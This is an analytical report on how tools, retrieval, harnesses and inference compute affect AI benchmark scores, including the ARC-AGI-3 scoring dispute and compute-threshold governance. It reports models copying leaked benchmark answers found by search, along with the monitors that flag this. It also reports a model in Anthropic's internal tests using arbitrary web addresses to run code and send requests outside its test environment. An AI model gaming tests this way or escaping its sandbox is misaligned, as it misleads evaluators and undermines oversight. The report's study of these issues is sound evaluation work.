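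A simple calculation shows how retrieval can lower a score. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without retrieval, $b$ its accuracy when the search finds a useful passage, and $c$ its accuracy when the search finds something irrelevant or misleading. If searches find a useful passage with probability $r$, the score with retrieval is $rb + (1-r)c$. This is higher than $a$ only if

$$r > \frac{a-c}{b-c}$$

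Suppose that useful passages raise accuracy to 90% and useless ones lower it to 40%. A model that scores 60% by itself then benefits if more than 40% of searches return useful passages, while a model that scores 80% needs more than 80% to do so. The same search engine can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. The harm disappears if the model can recognise and ignore useless passages, because its accuracy with them, $c$, then equals its accuracy without retrieval, $a$. How much retrieval helps therefore depends partly on a skill the model learns in training.

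Memory that persists between sessions carries a similar risk. If a system saves a wrong conclusion in a note, the note can cause errors in every later session that loads it, whereas a mistake made without such memory normally affects only the conversation it occurs in.

### Answers that a search can find

Web search can make benchmark scores misleading, mainly because the answers to public benchmarks are often online. A model may find a page that contains both the question and its answer, and copy the answer instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this search-time contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found it in every benchmark it examined. The worst case was an early medical benchmark, for which a model could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from the web.

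Even a little contamination could explain gains as small as those on Humanity's Last Exam. If a search can find the answers to a fraction $q$ of the questions, and the model would have got a fraction $a$ of those right without searching, copying adds up to $q(1-a)$ to the score. If $a$ is 60%, leaked answers to 10% of the questions could add 4 points, as much as Fable 5.1 gained from all its tools, and leaked answers to 25% could add 10 points.

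Anthropic blocks its search and page-opening tools from sites known to discuss this exam. Another model, Claude Opus 5, then reviews the record of every run and flags any in which the tested model seems to have found answers on such a site. Anthropic counts the confirmed cases as wrong.

Anthropic also limited the tool that opens pages to addresses that had already appeared in search results or on pages the model had opened. In internal tests, Anthropic had found that if a model could open any address it made up, it could use public websites to run its own code outside the test environment and send requests anywhere on the web. A list of permitted tools can thus understate what a model can do with them, since an evaluator who meant to let the model read pages but not run code could have allowed both.

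Anthropic (2026) reported in the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 that a better detector found three more cases of cheating, which lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. That is about the expected drop, since three questions out of 2,500 are worth 0.12 points. The drop reflects only the cases that the first detector missed. To measure the full effect of the precautions, an evaluator would have to run the same system with and without them.

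These precautions could leave the score too high or too low. A blocklist misses copies of the questions on unlisted sites, and a reviewing model can overlook a copied answer. But counting every confirmed case as wrong penalises the system for questions it might have solved anyway. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as when a system finds the research paper a question was taken from, as a good researcher would.

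*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends sandboxes that keep benchmark material out of reach, complete records of searches and pages for auditors to inspect, and private or freshly generated questions. But a sandbox without the live web tests a weaker system than the one people use, and outsiders can't check the quality of private questions. Freshly generated questions avoid both problems, but scores from different batches are comparable only if the batches are equally difficult.

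### Whether tools hide missing abilities

Even an honestly reported score with tools may be misleading about the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), argue that retrieval and very long inputs can hide a model's missing abilities. Software can add a record of past work to every input, so the system seems to remember although the model has stored nothing. A search engine can likewise make up for a model's unreliable recall.

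Their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) therefore scores ten abilities separately, each worth 10 points out of 100, against the standard of a well-educated adult. Two of the ten are storing new information for the long term and retrieving it. Retrieval's score gives 6 points for producing ideas and words quickly and 4 for recalling facts accurately without inventing them.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) agrees that many models use large inputs or retrieval "to fake persistence", but thinks the definition penalises this too lightly. A system that could store nothing between sessions would lose only 10 points out of 100, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent.

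Like AI systems, people use tools such as books and instruments. A hospital wants to know how well doctors treat patients with the scanners, records and reference works they normally use, and it would learn little from an exam without them. If a tool works as well as the ability a model lacks, the difference may not matter to anyone who relies on the results.

The comparison with people is imperfect, though. A doctor who keeps looking up the same drug eventually remembers the dose and notices when it doesn't suit a patient, whereas a model with fixed weights has to read the page again every time. Doctors also learn a great deal that nobody writes down, which retrieval can't supply.

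How well substitutes for memory work depends partly on the scale of the project, and models are getting better at using long inputs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in inputs of roughly 500,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A long input can therefore stand in for memory when the project's whole record fits inside it. A project that runs for years would depend on notes and search, and on whether the model searches for the right things.

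The right score to use depends on the decision. Fable 5.1's 42.6% on Chartography is the better guide for a researcher looking for weaknesses in the model's vision. A company deciding whether to let the system read its charts needs the 86.2% scored with tools, if it will supply the same tools.

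## The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 scores

In 2026, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of general intelligence, disagreed publicly about scores on the foundation's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The dispute was over whether a record of a model's own earlier reasoning counts as part of the model or as an addition to it. Such a record is harder to classify than an image cropper, which is plainly an addition.

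### Games with no instructions

The foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games from an in-house studio. On each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and replies with one action, such as a key press or a click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and how to win from how the grid changes. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. People play on a screen, while models receive the grid as text.

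Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. This is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve all the games, so a typical person might not finish them all.

Scores depend on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for the level is

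$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. A model that takes 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores 1%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels carry more weight. A model earns a small bonus for beating the baseline on a level, but no game can score above 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as the tester is willing to pay. At launch, no leading model scored above 0.5%.

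### Why the main ranking excluded custom scaffolds

ARC Prize wanted ARC-AGI-3 to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the engineers around it. Anyone can play 25 of its games online, so a developer could build a scaffold around their rules. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on the public games can mean. It also objected to scaffolds that contain general strategies for this type of game, because they would raise ARC-AGI-3 scores without making the model better at anything else.

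The main ranking therefore used 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize shows only to the models it tests. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools. Results from custom scaffolds went on a separate community leaderboard. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, defended the policy in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. He argued that ordinary people can play these games without instructions or tools, so an artificial general intelligence shouldn't need special help either.

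ARC Prize tested the models with a minimal scaffold, though it described this as testing without a harness. A model can't play a game without some software around it. ARC Prize's program sent the model the grid, carried out the action in the model's reply and included the whole reply in the next prompt, so the model could leave itself notes.

The early evidence for the policy came from scaffolds that ARC Prize hired researchers to build around three public games. ARC Prize then tried the scaffolds on the full public set. In a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with a Duke University scaffold that let it search its past moves with Python code. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold. ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grid and use the controls well enough, and that scaffolds built for familiar games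 don't help with unfamiliar ones.

The first conclusion is sound, but these two games only weakly support the second. The Decoder described TR87 as a game the designers knew, but the technical report lists three games that the designers targeted, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them. By the report's account, then, the Duke scaffold worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. ARC Prize mentions a similar split across the wider set of games but doesn't give the other scores.

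Results from ARC Prize's own contest, which uses a further 55 hidden games, are also mixed. In an early round, ARC Prize reported that one winning entry got its best score with all its extra machinery switched off. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the company Tufa Labs had won with 72.56%. A system built for the contest can therefore do well on games its designers have never seen. But contestants may also train their models for such games, so the result doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

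### The July dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize's *Results* list shows OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scoring 7.78% in early July 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scoring 30.16% two weeks later. OpenAI was puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple puzzle games. It gave its explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

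GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI tested, reasons privately before each reply. ARC Prize's program discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each turn, though it still received its past moves and brief notes. The program also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 grids. The sixth level of one game takes people about 50 moves, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

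OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced old history with a summary, a method called compaction, instead of deleting it. Any customer can use both settings through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. With these changes, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

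Both figures come from the 25 public games, and the score does nearly triple. The official 7.8% comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared 7.8% with 38.3%, which would be nearly a fivefold rise, without mentioning that the two scores come from different sets of games.

The comparison with Opus 5 also mixes two sets of games. The Decoder reported that Sol had beaten Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games in ARC Prize's own harness, so Sol was slightly behind on the same games, even with OpenAI's preferred settings.

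Chollet replied that ARC Prize would still bar scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark", but that general settings available to all customers were fair. Chollet added that using different settings for different companies might make scores harder to compare, but that this was acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

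The two settings contain no information about the games, so ARC Prize's objection to tailored scaffolds doesn't apply to them. By discarding the model's reasoning, ARC Prize had also imposed a handicap that none of its human testers had, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize published its results with both test harnesses. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features compact long conversations and preserve hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize doesn't add tools such as code execution to either harness by default.

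The table gives the scores and rounded costs on the semi-private games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,100 | \$17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | \$37,300 | \$18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$40,700 | \$18,800 |
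| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | \$48,100 | \$19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | \$38,200 | \$21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | \$49,800 | \$23,500 |

Reasoning effort had little effect on Astra's score with the adapter. Its lowest score with the adapter was still 34 points above its best in the Standard harness, and runs with the adapter were cheaper at every effort setting. All twelve runs cost more than the \$10,000 limit in ARC Prize's current policy, so a tester following it would have had to stop them early.

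Astra often failed to finish games in the Standard harness, so wasted moves alone probably don't explain the gap in scores. They could in principle, because a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, there were 480 combinations of game and effort level, and Astra finished only 167 of them under both harnesses. Its adapter scores were too high for it to have failed many games there.

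The 61-point gap in the bottom row of the table is puzzling because, if Astra produces no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapter has none to preserve. In that case, most of the gap would have to come from differences in how the harnesses handle the visible history. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published separate scores for each memory feature. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so chance may explain some oddities, such as the Standard score being lower with low effort than with none.

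At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed humans in action efficiency, but not in cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost about \$342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about \$13 per attempted game before bonuses.

OpenAI's launch post announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. So about 55 points of the apparent 92-point rise came from changing the model and about 37 from changing the harness.

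However, better memory settings weren't enough without a better model. *Algebraic World Model* reports that on the public games, Sol scored 38.3% with its reasoning preserved and its history compacted, while Astra scored 100% with the adapter.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The latest scores come from Faisal, except the 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's results list. That list omits the name of the harness, but its figures for the other models match those models' adapter scores.

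| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra comes first with the adapter. The adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to tell these models apart, so the Standard harness is more useful for ranking them.

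### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Some developers have gone much further than preserving reasoning. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the software vendor Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents doesn't name the games it ran, but there were 25, the same number as in the public set, and ARC Prize doesn't give outside developers access to the games used for the official score. The right baseline is therefore almost certainly the public-set score of 40.7%, which would make the gain 59 points instead of 70.

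The scaffold that Strands Agents calls minimal let Opus 5 search a log of the whole game and write and run programs. The model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. Much of the improvement may come from these tools. The vendor published its code, so others can check the result, but it has an interest in a high score.

Other groups report similar results. *Algebraic World Model* describes a system in which Opus 5 builds an explicit model of each game's rules and runs code. The system scored 99.9% on the public games. In 22 of them, though, the certified playthrough followed uncertified sessions in the same run, so the certified action counts may leave out some of the exploration. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that a scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%. The scaffold told the model to write a program predicting the effect of each action, and the model revised the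 program whenever a prediction was wrong.

| Model and scaffold | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize's harness | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning preserved and history compacted | 38.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Nvidia's scaffold | 85.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC Prize's harness | 40.7% | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, *Algebraic World Model* | 99.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, Strands Agents | 99.95% | – |

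These scaffolds make a large difference on the public games, but the table has no scores for them on hidden ones. One contestant told ARC Prize that results on the public games were a poor guide to the contest ranking. ARC Prize's technical report describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, but its current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The official scores of Sol and Opus 5 fit the technical report, since both did better on the public games.

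### Which settings belong to the model

OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and that customers use them this way, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under unusual conditions. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own visible notes, and it values a common interface for comparing companies.

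TNW argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. But TNW also notes that any developer can use the adapter's features, so OpenAI's customers can buy them. The 62.7% score also came from an assembled system, since the Standard harness is software around the model's weights.

The source of the extra help matters more. In a tailored scaffold, some of the help comes from engineers who know the games, whereas the extra material the adapter provides is the model's own earlier work. The 99.9% score is therefore better evidence of what Astra's weights can do on these games, and the 62.7% score measures how well they do when only visible notes are kept.

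The adapter makes independent testing harder because ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning that passes from one request to the next, and has to rely on the company's software to handle it properly.

With the same weights, Astra scored well below the human baseline in one harness and above it in the other. The only deliberate difference between the harnesses was what the model could remember. The result also depends on the choice of human standard. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48%. Astra beat that score in both harnesses at maximum effort, but only with the adapter at medium effort.

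The gap may be much smaller on other kinds of work. A player has to discover the rules of these games over many moves, so losing earlier reasoning probably does more harm than it would in an exam with separate questions. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems, and that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Astra's score on the games was near-perfect, but according to TNW it scored 61 on a broad index of other tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced and five points below Claude Fable 5.1.

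## Estimates of the gains in units of training compute

A change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points, while search and code raised Claude Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam by only 4. These gains are hard to compare, because a point may be much harder to earn on one benchmark than on the other. In a 2023 survey for Epoch AI, Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Several laws and proposals set their limits in training compute, so it also gives a rough idea of how far a system can effectively exceed such a limit.

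### From a score to a multiple of training compute

To calculate the gain from an improvement, researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute $C$, then add the improvement and measure the new score. They then estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model of the same family would need to reach the new score without the improvement. The gain is $C'/C$.

One of the survey's examples is a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on school mathematics problems. They used two versions of GPT-3, one with 175 billion parameters and one with between 6 and 7 billion, and trained both further on 7,500 problems. They had the smaller model write 100 solutions to each test problem. A second copy of that model, trained to predict whether a solution was right, picked the most promising one. With this verifier, the smaller model beat the larger model without one. Both models were originally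 trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute differed by the ratio of their sizes, about 26. Because the smaller model did better, $C'$ must be more than 26 times $C$, and the survey records the gain as "greater than 26".

The method saved training compute by using more inference compute. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the compute of the original training run, but answering each question now took about 200 times as much compute, because the system wrote 100 solutions and then reread them all to rate them. Even though the smaller model needs less compute per answer, the total was nearly eight times what the larger model uses for one answer.

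Often no larger model has a suitable score, so Davidson and colleagues sometimes fit a line instead. If the score rises by $\beta$ points for every tenfold increase in training compute, an improvement of $\Delta$ points is worth

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{\Delta/\beta}$$

This figure is very sensitive to $\beta$. LATS, an agent that searches through possible sequences of actions, scored 39 points more than the ReAct loop on HotpotQA. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the training compute, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. If GPT-4's lead had been 30 points, the multiple would have been about 20. The line is fitted to only two models, and Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain.

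### What the 2023 survey found

Across the survey's five categories of improvement, from tools to fine-tuning data, Epoch AI reported that some methods gave the same gains as using 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the training cost. That percentage includes only the compute for any extra training, not inference or the engineers' work. The table shows which methods needed extra training.

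| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference cost, as a multiple | Weights changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 | No |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 | No |
| LATS agent | Over 10 on short programming tasks | None | 80 | No |
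| Verifier choosing from 100 solutions | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 | Yes, to make the verifier |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 | Yes |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | 1 | Yes |
| Retrieval of similar text | Over 43 on one dataset, less on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 | Yes |
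| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 | Yes |
| Cleaner scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 | Yes |

The survey shows that inference compute can replace a lot of training compute on some tasks. In the clearest case, a version of the programming system AlphaCode with 300 million parameters, drawing a million candidate programs per problem, beat a version with 9 billion parameters that drew a thousand. The larger version had used about 100 times as much training compute. But every method that left the weights unchanged used several times more inference compute, so the survey doesn't show that a developer can get a large gain from fixed weights with almost no extra compute.

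These results come from older models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. A current model that already reasons at length would probably gain little from a prompt telling it to think step by step. The 2023 figures may have been too high even at the time. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reasons to choose flattering benchmarks. They also point out that the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, which made the methods tested against it look better. They found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they recalculated it with a newer set of models.

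### Why the gains vary and do not multiply

A gain measured on one task may not exist on another. Toolformer had access to a translation system, but its translation scores did not improve significantly. A very large multiple may also mean only that more training hardly helps on a particular benchmark, since the multiple in the formula above grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. The multiple has no meaning for tasks that a bare model can't attempt, so Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the agent scaffolds they reviewed. The measure is therefore least useful for agent scaffolds, the systems people now use most for long tasks.

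The gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of training methods, replaces the single multiple with a function $f(C)$. A new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$, and $f$ may differ at other values of $C$. A multiple of 10 measured on a small model in 2023 may be 3 or 30 for a model a thousand times larger.

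Multiplying the gains in the table's first three rows gives more than 2,300, which is not a reliable estimate of their combined effect. The figures come from different tasks and models, and two methods may correct the same mistakes. Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained on cleaned scientific text, shows how unpredictable combinations are. Davidson and colleagues estimate that on a set of university science problems, the training alone gave a gain of 67, and adding a majority vote raised it to 2,400, a factor of 36. On school mathematics, the same vote raised the gain only from 5 to 6. They suspect that returns usually diminish as more methods are added, but had too little data to test this.

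### Later measurements

METR reported its own experiment in March 2024. It gave agents 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering science questions with a web browser. In the simplest scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time straight after its main training run, and the June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had the model propose eight actions at each step for a second trained model to choose from. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

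OpenAI's further training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. Davidson and colleagues estimate that those two generations differ roughly tenfold in training compute, which would make METR's own 8-point gain equivalent to about a doubling of training compute. METR concluded that it is hard to get large gains from a model that has already been trained competently as an agent. It also warned that it had tried only some of the obvious techniques and had spent just a day or two on prompts for the version without the further training. The agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, whereas the newest models in AISI's tests continue to improve far beyond that, so METR's result is weak evidence about what scaffolds can add today.

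SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk assessment, wanted to know how such gains would grow over time, because people can keep improving the system around a model for years after its weights are released or stolen. In a write-up for SaferAI, Eli and Joel extended the 2023 survey to derive a trend, but described the results as "very rough estimates". Their main finding was that the data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how well methods combine, and for direct tests of dangerous abilities rather than an average multiple.

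Epoch AI's newer *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's models. It used the curve to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across the models and benchmarks tested, the gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. About a tenth of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement.

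Some of this tenfold gain came from changes to the weights, because developers had trained the reasoning models further. To separate the effects of further training and longer reasoning, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. The two effects contributed about equally, and because they multiply, each was worth a factor of about three. Longer reasoning may account for more of the gain than this, because 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended reasoning switched off. The comparison also assumes that 3.7 Sonnet was simply 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Epoch AI considers plausible but can't confirm.

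### A model below the line

Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, as a US executive order did until President Trump revoked it. A model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a common estimate for GPT-4, used a fifth of that. With a tenfold gain, it performs like a model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations on tasks where the gain applies. The law still doesn't cover it, because its training compute hasn't changed.

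Reasoning models are a poor source for that tenfold gain if the weights must stay fixed. With only the factor of about three from longer reasoning, the model performs like one trained with about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is below the line. Whether it crosses the line therefore depends on how much more inference compute the operator adds and how long the extra compute keeps helping.

The philosopher Toby Ord made this the basis of an argument against such thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. If an operator multiplies inference compute by $m$, a model trained with $C$ operations performs like one trained with

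$$C \cdot m^{0.7}$$

Using ten times the inference compute has the same effect as using five times the training compute, which would bring the model in the example exactly to the line. Ord's own example is a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations. With 10,000 times the inference compute, it would perform like one trained with about $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which Ord rounds to $10^{27}$.

Giving every user of a popular product such a large increase would be prohibitively expensive, but an operator could reserve it for a few important tasks at a small cost compared with training. Ord acknowledges that many methods of using more inference compute eventually stop helping, but expects companies to keep raising that limit. Adding inference compute to the legal threshold would also be difficult, because the law would then regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself.

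The law mostly does not address this issue. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's developing code of practice, and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference. Further training that uses little compute can also fall outside the rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. No method in the table above used more than 10% of that compute.

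*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, divides the problem into three gaps. First, developers can match leading systems by giving a model below the threshold enough inference. Second, safety tests with a fixed budget don't show what the model can do when an operator later raises the budget. Third, outside auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, or can't be sure that the reasoning they see reflects how the model reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi argues that all three gaps widen when software calls a model hundreds of times on one task.

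The second gap has the best support, since AISI's experiments show that scores keep rising well past the usual budgets. The evidence for the first is weaker. Caparelli Piochi's example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after training with only about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. But R1 is a reasoning model, so its developers had trained it to use inference well. The example shows that a training-compute threshold can miss a strong model, but it doesn't show that inference alone made R1 strong.

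Caparelli Piochi also writes that the inference compute of agents can far exceed the compute used to train the model. This can be true of all users' inference combined, but hardly of a single task. Ord roughly estimates that inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has generated as many tokens as it was trained on, about 10 trillion for a model like GPT-4. A task with 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each would total 50 million tokens.

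### A reply from MIRI's fellowship

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that relies heavily on training compute. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. A separate limit of $10^{23}$ would apply to further training of finished models. The model in Ord's example, which starts at $10^{24}$, would therefore be exactly at the agreement's upper limit for training runs.

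*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) defends the use of these thresholds. The article came out of a fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team and doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view. Based on published scores on four benchmarks, it argues that inference "does not completely break the thresholds". Returns to inference compute diminish, and in every period scores level off beyond some number of tokens. Models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget, so the best performance requires plenty of both training and inference compute. Reaching the same score with a tenth of the training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). On harder benchmarks, larger models also tend to gain more from each extra token, so a small model can't easily catch up by reasoning for longer.

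The exchange rate is almost the same as Ord's own, so it does not rebut Ord's argument. If 1.4 factors of ten in inference compute replace one in training compute, then one factor of ten in inference replaces about 0.7 in training. The true rate in these data may be even more favourable to inference. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to reach the same score on a set of science questions, which is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 factors of ten. Smaller models also use less compute per token, so the difference in inference compute is probably smaller still.

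A training limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP is meant to keep everyone below some level of ability. If a model under the limit can reach that level with enough inference compute, the limit does not achieve this, even though a model trained with more compute would do better still at every inference budget.

The argument therefore depends on the levelling off, for which the evidence is thin. Each point in the data is a published run of a model at an ordinary setting, so the curves compare different models instead of following one model as its budget grows. If the token counts are totals for a whole benchmark, as the description of the data suggests, 1.6 million tokens is only about 8,000 per science question. McFadyen and colleagues tested budgets of up to 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam and still found gains, though they found almost none on HealthBench. Ruiloba Portilla also notes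 that the data leave out repeated sampling, that most training-compute figures for closed models are estimates, and that the largest useful budget has generally grown over time.

The comparison of larger and smaller models is more persuasive. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from each extra token. If this pattern holds generally, Ord's fixed rate overstates how much small models gain from extra tokens on the hardest tasks, which matter most for a superintelligence threshold. But on another benchmark the smaller model gained more, and two models at two effort settings can't establish a general rule.

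### Inference that produces training data

Ord's second argument is about inference during training. A developer can give a model a large inference budget, keep its best answers and train a new model to produce them directly. The new model then gets a large inference budget, and the process repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its network suggested moves, a search program called the network thousands of times to look further ahead, and training taught the network to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days, the network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are in the low 3,000s, so training had given the network roughly professional strength even without search.

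Language models may not improve in this way for long. Ord lists several obstacles, including early plateaus and years of engineering work. Go also has a clear winner, while most questions put to a language model have no such clear measure of success. But if the method works, it would affect a threshold differently from inference at deployment, because the ability ends up in new weights and a test of those weights could detect it, even with a small budget.

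A count of training compute reflects the effect of training on generated data only if it includes the compute used to generate that data. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), developers must count some of this compute. For example, a developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But the developer need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train a parent model for distillation. A long series of models, each distilled from the one before, could therefore use much more compute in total than the official count for the last model.

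Ruiloba Portilla concedes that this argument "remains a challenge". Developers increasingly train small models on more data than would minimise training cost, which makes generating text in bulk cheap. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors of 27 and 32,000. Public data can't show whether any company is running the full loop.

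### How much margin a threshold needs

A compute threshold that only triggers closer inspection can tolerate some error. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends thresholds on these grounds, as an initial filter before other checks. A prohibition based on training compute alone has no second check, so its limit has to be low enough to allow for whatever people may later add to the model.

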